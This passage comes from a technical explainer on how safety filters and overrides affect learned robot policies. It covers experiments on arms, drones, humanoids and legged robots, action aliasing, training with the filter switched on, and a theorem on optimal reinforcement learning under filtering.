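| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

The filters should be compared with a success rate of 0.70, not the unprotected average of 0.91. Every filter in the table worked on joint angles, and converting the policy's gripper movements into joint angles lowered success to 0.70 before any filter intervened, probably because of small inaccuracies. From that baseline, braking along the path did not measurably lower success, while the control barrier function reduced it almost to zero.

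Römer and colleagues then used a real Franka arm for three tasks close to people: sorting blocks, taking a block from a moving hand, and putting a fork of food into a mouth (a printed face stood in for the person in the measured runs). Across 30 runs for each combination of task and policy, average success was 79 per cent without a filter and 80 per cent with PACS. Every run without a filter had at least one safety violation, while no run with PACS had any. A violation meant that the arm could have touched the person while moving too fast, given where each might move next, not necessarily that it hit anyone.

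In the sorting task, the arm completed 43 per cent of runs with a control barrier function and 80 per cent with PACS. A plot of the gripper's positions shows that the barrier function often pushed the arm outside the region that the demonstrations covered. When the policy did recover, it usually took a few seconds, so the average duration was longer with the barrier function (35.8 seconds) than with PACS (32.6 seconds).

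Success fell much less on the real arm than in simulation, where the barrier function averaged 0.04. That figure therefore applies to one filter in a demanding test and is not typical of control barrier functions.

Braking can itself create an unfamiliar situation if the policy receives the arm's velocity as input. In the demonstrations, an arm halfway to a block is nearly always moving. If the filter stops it there, the policy receives a familiar position combined with zero velocity, which it rarely saw in training. Römer and colleagues therefore gave their real-world policies only camera images and joint angles, so a stopped arm and a moving one produce much the same input at the same point. When the person moves away, the policy continues as if the arm had never stopped.

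They did not test a policy that receives velocity, so the size of this benefit is unknown. In the simulations, the policy received the positions from the last two time steps, from which a network could calculate speed, and braking still did no measurable harm. Leaving out velocity would be harder for a walking robot or a racing drone, which needs that information to stay upright or on course.

### Demonstrating more ways to do a task

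Braking along the path fails if something stays in the way. If the person leaves a bag between the gripper and the block, the arm will wait indefinitely unless the filter steers it around the bag. The policy must then be able to continue from the other side.

Huang and colleagues approached this by changing the demonstrations. They used a real arm for two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, and placed an obstacle on the direct path in every test. They fine-tuned two vision-language-action models, π<sub>0.5</sub> and GR00T N1.5, on 50 shared demonstrations plus 150 of one of three kinds:

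- ordinary demonstrations that took the direct path, with any obstacle out of the way
- diverse demonstrations that took curved paths or passed to the left or right, with no obstacle blocking the path
- avoidance demonstrations that passed above, left or right of an obstacle on the path.

In the filtered runs, a control barrier function kept the gripper away from the obstacle. None of these runs included a collision, while every unfiltered run did. The table shows how often the robot finished the task in 20 runs.

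| | No filter, ordinary | Filter, ordinary | Filter, diverse | Filter, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π<sub>0.5</sub> | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π<sub>0.5</sub> | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The first two columns compare the same trained policy with and without the filter. Success fell in three of the four cases, and π<sub>0.5</sub> finished only one run in 20 on each task with the filter. The filter and the number of demonstrations are the same in the last two columns, so the improvement comes from the variety of the demonstrations.

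Huang and colleagues give a short proof of why this can work. Suppose a fraction β of the demonstrations comes from a new collection method with distribution *p*<sub>ν</sub>, so the combined training distribution is (1 − β)*p*<sub>0</sub> + β*p*<sub>ν</sub>. If *p*<sub>ν</sub> is closer to *p*<sub>S</sub> than *p*<sub>0</sub> is, the combined distribution is also closer to *p*<sub>S</sub> than *p*<sub>0</sub> is. The proof treats *p*<sub>S</sub> as fixed, although a retrained policy will visit somewhat different situations. Developers also still have to judge which new demonstrations resemble the situations that the filter will create.

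The experiments suggest that this judgement need not be precise. The diverse demonstrations required no knowledge of the obstacle, but with the filter they outperformed ordinary ones by at least 20 percentage points in every test with obstacles of unfamiliar size, type or location. Some of the skill also transferred between tasks. π<sub>0.5</sub> closed the drawer safely in 65 per cent of runs after training on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer, compared with 5 per cent after training on ordinary demonstrations alone.

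The filter was still necessary with the varied demonstrations. Without it, π<sub>0.5</sub> avoided collisions in the sponge task in 80 per cent of runs after diverse demonstrations and 65 per cent after avoidance demonstrations. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50 and 35 per cent.

### When the policy and the filter keep opposing each other

A robot can also fail in situations that its policy's training covered well, if the policy keeps proposing actions that the filter overrides. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes *chattering*, in which the policy moves the robot toward a safety limit, the filter moves it back, and the cycle repeats. The warehouse robot that alternated between holding its speed and braking fully was a mild case. Chattering can also make the filter fail, because engineers may not have checked the filter's model of the robot's motion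 for commands that change so rapidly.

At other times the robot stops completely, like the warehouse robot whose goal was behind the pallet. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed this mathematically. They started with a controller that, on its own, reaches its goal from every starting point, and added a filter that always keeps the robot safe. They showed that the combination can stop short of the goal, cycle forever or move ever further away.

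A standstill occurs at the edge of the safe region, where the controller's motion points directly into the obstacle and the filter's correction cancels it exactly. For example, a robot driving toward a goal behind a round pillar stops at the pillar if it is heading for the exact centre. The slightest deviation to one side lets it slide around, so this standstill rarely matters in practice. Other standstill points attract the robot from a whole region of starting positions. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a non-convex obstacle where such a point exists for every controller that would reach the goal without the filter. Making the filter more or less cautious does not remove a standstill point, although suitable settings can rule out endless cycles for systems with two state variables.

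These results concern controllers in general, including hand-written ones, so unfamiliar situations cannot be the only reason that combinations fail. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) adds that a robot may never reach its target around a concave obstacle, even when there is no point where it would freeze. Training can make the problem worse. A policy that responds only to the current image and joint angles will keep proposing much the same action while the robot stands still. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier findings that policies that do not account for their filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions.

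Humanoid robots can fail more violently because they have to balance while the filter intervenes. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) examines trackers, networks that turn a reference movement into joint commands. In one simulated example, the filter moved the robot's torso away from an obstacle. The robot then bent sharply forward and raised a knee, which it did not do without the filter. While it was still regaining its balance, its hand came near another obstacle and the filter intervened again. About two seconds later, the robot was more upright but still out of place.

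The tracker also lacked the information it needed to work with the filter. Suppose a ball hangs just left of the hand's path in one scene and just right of it in another. The hand should move right in the first scene and left in the second, but a tracker that receives no information about the ball gets the same inputs in both until the filter first intervenes.

Mohnot and colleagues then had a real Unitree G1 humanoid reach towards a basketball, following a reference movement that entered the zone the filter protected. They tested two trackers that had been trained without the filter. With TWIST2 and the filter active, the robot thrashed so violently that operators had to use the emergency stop in five of ten trials, and it still broke the clearance limit 47 per cent of the time on average. After TWIST2 was trained further with the filter active, the robot needed no emergency stops. With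 SONIC, it needed none before or after further training. A policy trained without a filter can therefore sometimes cope with one. SONIC may have coped because its original training was much more extensive, but the experiment did not test this.

### Motors, delays and lower-level controllers

An override is only one of the things that can alter or delay how a robot carries out a policy's command. Most policies for legged robots learn in simulation, where a joint may respond to commands almost perfectly. Real motors smooth out rapid changes in torque, which delays the response and limits its peak (*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, 2025). In *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter estimated a delay of 7.5 milliseconds on two four-legged robots, ANYmal and Tytan. A joint turning at ANYmal's top speed of 8.5 radians per second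 moves nearly four degrees in that time. A lower-level controller, which converts the policy's target positions into motor currents, can alter the movement further.

If training leaves out a robot's safety filters or hidden low-level control loops, the robot moves differently than it did in training and so encounters different situations. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the causes of the gap between movements in training and on the real robot.

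Kovalev and colleagues measured the effect of the simulator's motor model on a small legged robot called miniPi. They trained two walking policies that differed only in that model. One model used the default settings. For the other, they adjusted the joints' inertia, friction and damping until the simulated movements matched recordings of real ones. They then tested each policy on the real robot in ten seven-second attempts to walk straight ahead.

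| | Default motor model | Fitted motor model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | 1.12 m | 1.64 m |
| Unwanted rotation | 109° | 27° |

With the default model, the robot turned more than 90 degrees off course. Neither policy was trained with randomised physics, a common precaution that might have reduced the difference. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes another experiment, in which a four-legged Unitree Go2 had springs added to its joints. Under its original policy, the robot drifted by more than two metres and could not walk sideways in one direction.

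Developers notice an inaccurate motor model the first time they run the robot, because it alters almost every action slightly. A safety filter, however, may pass every action unchanged for weeks and then alter dozens in a row by large amounts. Ordinary test runs, in which nothing dangerous happens, will therefore not show whether the policy can recover from an intervention. Testers have to trigger the override deliberately and then let the task continue.

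Developers can close the gap by changing either the training or the software that acts on the policy's commands. Bjelonic and colleagues use a small override that stops a motor from pushing a joint into its mechanical limit, and they run it both in simulation and on the robot, so the policy trains with its effects. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) instead redesigns the motor controller so that a real joint responds like the simulator's ideal one, as far as its strength and speed allow. Similarly, PACS leaves the policy unchanged and restricts the safety filter to interventions the policy can handle.

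### Overrides that cause little disruption

The argument does not apply to every intervention. If the override ends the task, for example by stopping the robot until a person restarts it from its usual position, the policy never has to act in an unfamiliar place. A small, brief correction may also leave the robot within the range the demonstrations covered.

In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested a filter that mostly chooses among the policy's own proposals. The filter runs the policy's usual choice in an exact copy of the simulation. If that choice would break a safety rule, such as by pushing a bystander object more than 5 mm, the filter tries 15 other action sequences from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all of them are unsafe, it also considers a short lifting motion.

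Across eight pairings of policy and benchmark, the share of runs without a violation rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. The largest fall in task success was from 88 to 83 per cent. In a further test on that benchmark, Bolla skipped the policy's other proposals and tried only the lifting motions. Success then fell by 7 points instead of 5, and most of the safety gain remained. Choosing among the policy's own proposals seems to explain only part of why success fell so little. The filter also rarely intervened, which may explain the rest. It replaced the usual choice of π<sub>0.5</sub> in fewer than 5 per cent of decisions on the two main benchmarks. No real robot has an exact simulation of its surroundings, and this filter took 5 to 8 seconds to respond to an unsafe proposal.

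An override can also keep the robot in familiar states by moving it back to a point it has already passed. In simulation with one model, the rollback method in *SafeLoop* (2026) reduced hazards involving the robot's body from 22.9 to 5.7 per cent, while the success rate stayed at about 68 per cent.

An override can even raise task success if collisions would otherwise ruin the task. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a control barrier function to π<sub>0.5</sub> and ran 1,600 simulated episodes with household objects as obstacles. Collision-free episodes rose from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent, and task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent. Without the override, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which could then hide the target object.

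On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues observed that the arm sometimes avoided an obstacle and then failed because the filter had lifted it to a height rare in training. Task length does not fully explain the drop, because success on the same tasks rose from 35.8 to 43.8 per cent in a version where the arm could move its gripper but not rotate it.

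Huang and colleagues based their filter on this one and also used π<sub>0.5</sub>, but when they added the filter to a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations, its success rate fell to 5 per cent. Their obstacles blocked the direct path in every run, and the policy had learned each task only from demonstrations that took that path. In half of Hu and colleagues' scenarios, the obstacle was only near the target. The results most likely differ because Huang and colleagues' filter had to make large corrections to a policy with narrow training data.

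### The price of a safe failure

A robot that fails its task without hurting anyone may still be preferable to one that finishes dangerously. Plain success rates count a completed task as a success even if the robot caused damage along the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) shows examples in which an arm struck something with excessive force or displaced a bystander object but still completed its task.

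Filters look better when only runs that are both safe and successful are counted. In Huang and colleagues' tests with ordinary demonstrations, the filter raised the share of such runs from zero to between 5 and 40 per cent, even though it usually lowered the rate of success regardless of safety. In Bolla's simulation, the share of safe and successful runs rose by 19.5 percentage points on the benchmark where success regardless of safety fell most.

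Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much harm a collision would do. With π<sub>0.5</sub> and the sponge, the filter prevented a collision in every run but lowered the success rate by 25 percentage points. It was therefore worth using if preventing four collisions matters more than finishing one task. That is clearly true if the obstacle is a person, but less clear if it is an empty carton.

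The calculation assumes that the failure is safe. A policy in an unfamiliar situation may keep proposing dangerous actions, and the more it proposes, the more likely the filter is to miss one. The robot may also cause harm that the filter does not cover, for example by dropping a hot drink.

A humanoid cannot just pause, because it must keep balancing no matter what its filter does. Mohnot and colleagues kept the filter on in all their hardware trials, so they did not measure what TWIST2 would have done without it. If the robot would only have bumped the basketball, the thrashing that led to the emergency stops was probably more dangerous.

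## Training the policy with the override in place

Mohnot and colleagues' humanoid stopped thrashing after they trained its tracker further with the safety filter switched on. Reinforcement learning suits this because the policy learns from the results of its own actions. When the filter is on, its corrections affect those results, so the policy can adapt to them.

### A choice between two routes

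Suppose a warehouse robot can reach a loading bay in two ways. The direct route crosses a packing area and takes 10 time steps at full speed. People work there, so with the override on, the robot keeps braking and needs 30 steps. The other route follows the edge of the building and takes 16 steps, with or without the override. The engineers give the policy a reward of −1 for every step.

| Total reward | Direct route | Edge route |
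|---|---|---|
| Override off | −10 | −16 |
| Override on | −30 | −16 |

A policy trained without the override learns to take the direct route. If engineers then add the override, the policy keeps using that route, which now takes 30 steps. If they include the override during training, the policy learns to take the edge route instead and saves 14 steps on every trip. It needs no description of the override's rules, because the reward already reflects the delays.

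The first policy might also learn the edge route if its training penalised passing close to people. In this example, the penalties on the direct route would have to total more than six steps' worth of reward. The engineers would have to get that figure right without running the override.

### Which action the learner records

A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy using records of single steps. Each record holds the situation *s*, the action, the reward *r* and the next situation *s*′. With a filter in place, the recorded action can be either the policy's proposal *u* or the action the robot executed, *u*<sub>exec</sub>.

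The simplest method stores the policy's proposed action with the reward and next situation that followed from the executed action. The algorithm then treats the filter as part of the robot's surroundings. Algorithms that learn only from the current policy's own choices have to store the proposed action (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024, *Safety Filtering While Training*). Algorithms that can also learn from other sources may store the executed action instead, treating the filter as an expert. Those records describe the robot's motion correctly, but they contain no information about what happens when the policy proposes something unsafe.

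Storing the proposal has a drawback too. When the warehouse robot is 1.15 m from the pallet, a control barrier function with α = 5 requires it to brake at 1.25 m/s² or more. The robot therefore brakes at 1.25 m/s² whether the policy proposes to hold speed or to brake at 1 m/s². The reward and the next situation are identical, so the algorithm has no evidence that the second proposal was nearly right. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. It does most harm when the best action lies well inside the safe range, say braking at 1.5 m/s², because small changes to an unsafe proposal don't reveal which direction is better.

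The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for being corrected, *w*|*u* − *u*<sub>exec</sub>|², from the reward, where *w* is a weight that engineers choose. With *w* = 1, the penalty is 1.56 for proposing to hold speed and 0.06 for proposing to brake at 1 m/s², so the algorithm can now increase the reward by moving the proposal towards the safe range.

In principle, this penalty does not change which behaviour is best. If the filter leaves safe actions alone, a policy that proposes the best safe action is never corrected, so it is never penalised. But during training a policy explores partly at random, and when it is near a safety limit, some of its random proposals will cross that limit. A large penalty can therefore teach the policy to stay further from the limit than it needs to.

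Engineers can also build the filter into the policy as its last layer and compute gradients through it. Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable reward is the same as when the filter is treated as part of the environment. Aliasing remains, because the executed action is the same for every proposal between holding speed and braking at 1 m/s², so the gradient through the filter is zero. In their experiments, aliasing hurt this version more than the one with the filter outside the policy. With suitable extra penalties, though, it performed as well or better in a range of tasks.

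### A drone trained with its filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured what a policy gains from training with its filter. Their simulated drone, a Crazyflie, had five seconds to fly a figure of eight. At each of 250 steps it earned a reward of up to 1 for being close to its reference position, for a maximum score of 250. The limits on its position excluded the outermost 5 per cent of the figure, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without breaking them.

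Researchers trained a policy with a predictive safety filter that corrected its actions. The reward included a penalty for corrections, and every training flight began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. For comparison, they trained other policies without the filter, some with a penalty for breaking the limits. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points.

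| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for breaking limits | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty *w* = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, *w* = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, *w* = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, *w* = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

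With the filter on during the test, the best policy trained with the filter scored 7 per cent higher than the policy trained with neither the filter nor a penalty for breaking the limits. It scored only about 2 per cent higher than the best policy trained without the filter, a small difference compared with the variation between flights. A well-chosen penalty therefore achieved most of the gain in score. The filter had a much larger effect on safety during training, which matters most when the policy trains on a real robot.

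Training with all three changes also needed fewer flights. The policy passed a score of 200 after 2.5 times fewer steps than with standard training, although each step took about five times as long to compute. The drone's commands were smoother too, because the policy no longer kept issuing commands that the filter had to correct.

In five flights each on a real Crazyflie, the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty averaged 263.5 out of 375, the policy trained with the filter at *w* = 1 averaged 316.1, and the policy trained with only a penalty for breaking limits averaged 311.7. As in simulation, the policy trained with the filter scored clearly higher than the one trained with neither, and slightly higher than the one trained with only the penalty.

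### Policies that rely on the filter

The drone policy trained with *w* = 1 scored 214 with the filter and 31 without it. It had learned to control the drone and filter together, and could not do the task without the filter. With *w* = 10, the average score was the same with or without the filter, but the drone still exceeded its limits when the filter was off.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested 880 trained policies for this dependence by running each with its filter on and off. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They found that policies sometimes became dependent on the filter. In one set of two-dimensional docking tests, success fell from 92 to 34 per cent when they removed the filter. When training included a fixed penalty for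 each intervention, success fell less, from 73 to 46 per cent. In three-dimensional docking, policies trained with the penalty succeeded about 90 per cent of the time with or without the filter, and the pendulum policies showed no dependence. Policies trained in the same way also differed, depending on the random numbers used in training.

A policy's dependence on a safety filter can be useful if the filter always stays on. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes policies that choose both a control command and how long to hold it before computing the next one. Policies without a filter needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per run as policies trained with one. The policies trained with a filter could hold commands for longer because the filter would step in if a command became dangerous.

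However, dependence on the override weakens the case for using it as a second line of defence. The earlier estimate of one crash in a billion hours assumed that the network made a dangerous error only once in 100,000 hours. A policy that has learned to leave the braking to the override might propose a dangerous action every hour. If the override still missed one in 10,000 of these actions, the robot would crash about once in 10,000 hours.

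A common hope is that the policy will learn safe behaviour from the filter and eventually stop needing it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. In simulation, a car drifted through a long curve with its rear wheels sliding. A reinforcement learning planner proposed how sharply the car should turn, and a predictive filter adjusted the proposal to keep the car on the track. The filter's adjustments became steadily smaller in example episodes from successive stages of training.

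The planner trained and driven with the filter had a 26 per cent smaller average distance from the intended path and a 42 per cent smaller average heading error than the same planner trained and driven without it. The test does not separate the effect of filtered training from that of the filter's corrections during the drive. Zhou and colleagues suggest that engineers could omit the filter after enough training if computing time is short, but they report no drive in which the trained planner drove without it. Such a test is necessary because, as the drone and docking results show, even small corrections may be essential.

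Engineers who want a policy that is safe without the filter may do better to train it without the filter. When Hamilton and colleagues ranked training methods by how well the policies performed with the filter off, training without the filter and penalising violations of the safety limits was consistently among the best. The policy has to break the limits during this training, so the method suits only simulation or settings where violations do no damage.

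### When filtering costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that, under certain conditions, restricting a robot's actions with a safety filter does not reduce its performance below that of the best policy that never breaks the safety rules.

The theorem concerns a *perfect* filter. Let Ω be the largest set of situations from which some policy can keep the robot safe forever. In any situation *s* in Ω, an action is safe if the robot is certain to remain in Ω after taking it. A perfect filter φ turns every unsafe proposal into a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. The theorem also assumes that

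- every training run starts in Ω
- the robot's dynamics, the reward and the filter do not change over time
- rewards are bounded, and future rewards count for less by a factor γ < 1 at each step.

Suppose training with the filter produces a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment. If the robot then runs this policy through the same filter, its expected total reward is also within ε of the best safe policy's. As training improves and ε shrinks to zero, so does any loss of reward from filtering relative to the best safe policy.

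The proof compares two equations. In the filtered environment, the best achievable reward *V*(*s*) from situation *s* satisfies

*V*(*s*) = max over all actions *a* of { *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ E[*V*(*s*′)] },

where *s*′ is the situation that follows the filtered action φ(*s*, *a*), and E denotes the average over possible outcomes. For a robot that may choose only safe actions, the equation is

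*V*(*s*) = max over safe actions *a* of { *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*V*(*s*′)] }.

φ never produces an unsafe action and returns every safe proposal unchanged, so as *a* ranges over all possible proposals, φ(*s*, *a*) ranges over exactly the safe actions. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set of options. Because γ is less than 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two best values are equal. A policy earns the same reward in the filtered environment as its executed actions earn in the real one, because they are the same actions. A policy that is nearly optimal in the filtered environment is therefore nearly optimal in the real one.

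In the warehouse, the theorem guarantees only that filtered training can find the best safe trip. The robot's 10-step trip is ruled out because no safe policy can cross the packing area at full speed. The guarantee fails if the filter is too cautious. Suppose a robot could cross the packing area safely in 14 steps, but an overcautious filter stretches the crossing to 30. The policy will learn the 16-step edge route instead, and every trip will take two steps longer than necessary, however long the training lasts.

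The result also doesn't cover how long training takes. It preserves whatever convergence guarantee the learning algorithm already has, and large neural networks usually have none. Action aliasing is therefore compatible with the theorem, since it can slow learning or leave it stuck without changing which policy is best.

In two simulated driving tasks, policies trained with a filter matched or exceeded the rewards of policies trained by other methods. One filter, which simulated each proposed action to check that the car could still reach a safe stop, allowed no violations during task training across five repetitions. Another relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred in training without a filter. These counts exclude violations during the training of the filters' fallback policy, which took two million simulated steps, compared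 with 100,000 to 150,000 for the task policies. Engineers can reuse a filter for many tasks without repeating that training, as long as the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

### Training "agnostic" to the filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* describes the task policy as trained "entirely agnostic to the safety filter". In *Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues wrote that it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. The two claims seem to conflict on a quick reading, although three researchers worked on both papers.

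In the theorem, "agnostic" means only that the policy receives no model of the filter and no special reward for avoiding corrections. Every action still passes through the filter during training, and through the same filter afterwards. The warehouse robot was agnostic in this sense when it learned the edge route from delays alone. Wu and colleagues train their policies the same way. Neither paper supports training a policy without a filter and adding one later.

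Wu and colleagues tested that alternative in a game between two simulated four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the line at the opponent's end of a 5.2 m field. It loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second version, one robot attacks and the other defends.

They first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to force failures, then trained a task policy with the filter running. They also trained policies by four methods that build safety into the learning itself, and tested each of those policies with and without the same filter. In the table, each arrow points from the result without the filter to the result with it.

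| How the policy learned safety | Games won, symmetric | Games without own violation, symmetric | Games won, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run ends at a violation | 56.0% → 51.3% | 84.2% → 87.6% | 68.1% → 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% → 53.5% | 75.9% → 89.2% | 51.4% → 41.6% |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6% → 40.5% | 65.3% → 84.3% | 22.3% → 30.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% → 44.6% | 69.1% → 91.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% |
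| Filter in training and in play | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter after training made every policy safer but barely changed how often it won. A violation loses the game, so preventing violations should have produced more wins. The policies must therefore have lost more games in other ways. Wu and colleagues observed that the policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some situations, which triggered frequent interventions. In the attack-and-defence game, three of the four policies won fewer games with the filter than without it. The policy trained with the filter was about as safe as the safest of the others and won far more often.

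On a real Unitree Go2 playing against a person, the policy trained with the filter succeeded in seven of ten attacks and seven of ten defences. The best alternative succeeded in five attacks and six defences. This comparison is weaker evidence because it involved few trials and the alternatives ran without the filter.

Wu and colleagues also extended the theorem to two-player games. With perfect filters, if neither player can improve by changing strategy in the filtered game, then neither can improve by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. Their own filter was imperfect, since the robot still broke a rule in 10 per cent of symmetric games.

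### Blending actions instead of replacing them

The theorem covers the end of training, but an override can still prevent a policy from getting that far. In June 2026, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, argued that abrupt interventions disrupt learning, and proposed a gradual alternative called AutoSafe. The robot executes a blend of two actions,

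*u*<sub>exec</sub> = (1 − λ)*u* + λ*u*<sub>safe</sub>,

where *u*<sub>safe</sub> comes from a simple verified controller. The weight λ is 0 when the robot is well inside its safe region and rises to 1 at the edge, where the safe controller takes over completely.

Suppose λ is 0.25 and the safe controller would brake the warehouse robot at 2 m/s². If the policy proposes to hold speed, the robot brakes at 0.5 m/s², and if it proposes to brake at 1 m/s², the robot brakes at 1.25 m/s². The two proposals now have different results, so the algorithm can learn which is better. This removes action aliasing everywhere except at the edge.

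Training also adjusts a parameter *p* that sets how suddenly λ rises. If *m* is the remaining safety margin on a scale from 0 to 1, then λ = (e<sup>*p*(1 − *m*)</sup> − 1)/(e<sup>*p*</sup> − 1). With half the margin left, λ is 0.38 for *p* = 1 and 0.08 for *p* = 5. A policy whose task conflicts with the safe controller can therefore learn to keep control for longer.

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with two "hard intervention" methods: a Simplex switch and a filter based on control barrier functions. The table gives the average reward, with the number of safety violations in brackets, over five repetitions.

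| | No filter | Simplex switch | Barrier function | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 479 (74) | 385 (0) | 448 (44) | 478 (0) |
| Blood glucose control | −155 (24) | −124 (0) | −143 (13) | −131 (0) |
| Quadrotor | 0.6 (2,437) | 18 (50) | 132 (877) | 741 (0) |
| Four-legged robot | 602 (1,896) | 1,881 (0.2) | 13 (17,502) | 2,015 (0) |

The quadrotor result is strong evidence for AutoSafe. On the four-legged robot, AutoSafe's lead over the Simplex switch is much smaller than the standard deviations between repetitions (758 and 462), so the two may be equally good. The barrier function did very badly there, but it also allowed nine times as many violations as no filter at all, so its result is poor evidence about how well policies learn under a working filter. Cao and colleagues built this barrier directly from the limits on the robot's state and used the same setting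 for every task, which may explain the failures.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of abrupt switching more clearly. The safe controller always moved a cart towards the centre of its track, while the task was to hold the cart either at the centre or 10 or 20 cm away from it. With the Simplex switch, learning worked when the target was the centre. With the other targets, interventions stopped becoming rarer after about 20,000 steps, and the algorithm's estimates of future reward became increasingly inaccurate. With AutoSafe, the policy kept improving and needed less and less help from the safe controller.

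Hamilton and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in the docking tasks, where policies learned better under a Simplex switch than under a filter that makes small corrections. They attributed this to the switch intervening only at the last moment, which gives the policy more freedom to explore. Their filter was barrier-based, which causes aliasing, so their result does not contradict AutoSafe's. Together the two studies suggest that a policy learns best when the override either rarely intervenes or still lets the policy's proposal influence the outcome.

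### Imperfect filters, recorded demonstrations and later changes

No real filter is perfect, and training can make its mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the warehouse robot trains in a simulator with exact distance readings. The policy may learn to approach pallets at full speed and let the filter brake at the last moment, which loses no time and is safe in the simulator. If the real range finder overestimates distances, the robot will brake too late and hit the pallet, whereas a policy that braked early by itself could have stopped in time. Simulating the filter's sensor errors during training would reward the policy for keeping a larger margin, but only for errors engineers know about. Wu and colleagues list guarantees for imperfect filters as an open problem.

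These methods cannot be applied directly to policies trained only by imitation, which involves no reward or practice. Operators could record demonstrations with the filter running, so that the recordings include recoveries from its corrections, but they would have to stage enough dangerous moments to trigger it. An easier substitute is the kind of varied demonstrations used to make vision-language-action models robust to interventions, and PACS reduces the need for new data by braking along the planned path. Developers can also train an imitation policy further by reinforcement learning, but they then need a reward and either a realistic simulator or a robot that can practise safely. These are harder to provide for clearing a table than for flying a figure of eight.

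Engineers may also change the filter after training. If an update makes the override brake on the edge route too, and that route then takes 40 steps, the 30-step direct route becomes the better choice. The trained policy will still follow the edge until someone retrains it. A heavier load can have a similar effect because it changes the robot's braking distance and therefore which actions are safe.

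Small differences between the training filter and the final one seem tolerable. In simulation, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained the drone with a filter that minimised only its next correction, then tested it with one that minimised the next two. For the real flights, they fitted the filter's model to real data instead of simulated data. The policies still performed well in both cases. A new safety rule, such as a ban on entering part of the warehouse, is a much larger change. Engineers who add one should retrain the policy, or at least retest how it recovers from interventions.

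## Teaching safety to a single policy through broad experience

Training a policy with its safety filter on helps only with hazards that the filter can detect. Suppose a kitchen robot hands someone a knife blade-first. The arm moves slowly and stops at the right distance, so a filter that checks speeds and distances allows every action. To offer the handle instead, the robot has to recognise the knife and anticipate how the person will take it. Only the task policy has that information, which is the main reason to make it responsible for safety too, without separate reflexes that can overrule it.

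### Hazards that depend on context

A person's hand 20 cm from the gripper is in danger if the gripper holds a pan of hot oil, but the hand has to be that close if the robot is passing a towel. A distance rule strict enough for the pan would stop the robot from handing over the towel. Engineers can write exceptions, but only for cases they think of. A policy trained on varied experience can use everything in the camera image. It can also act earlier than an override, for example by carrying the pan along the far side of the kitchen. After a mistake, it can clean up.

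Sergey Levine, who helped lead the 2015 robot-arm experiment and co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, makes a similar case in The Peterman Post's 2026 interview, *Sergey Levine*. He says a driver who sees a fire truck and traffic cones will slow down, even in a completely new situation. He wants robots to apply the same common sense when something unexpected happens.

Levine doubts that engineers can avoid the problem by simplifying the robot's surroundings. In the 1990s, researchers hoped that magnetic sensors along highways would let cars drive themselves without advanced AI. He says the idea failed because of the unusual 1 per cent of cases, such as a person stepping into the road or rubbish lying on it. Waymo succeeded by working directly on the messy streets of San Francisco, and he expects robot manipulation to develop the same way. This history is a good reason to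 train robots in messy places, but not to remove their overrides, since Waymo keeps a separate layer that checks its cars' planned paths.

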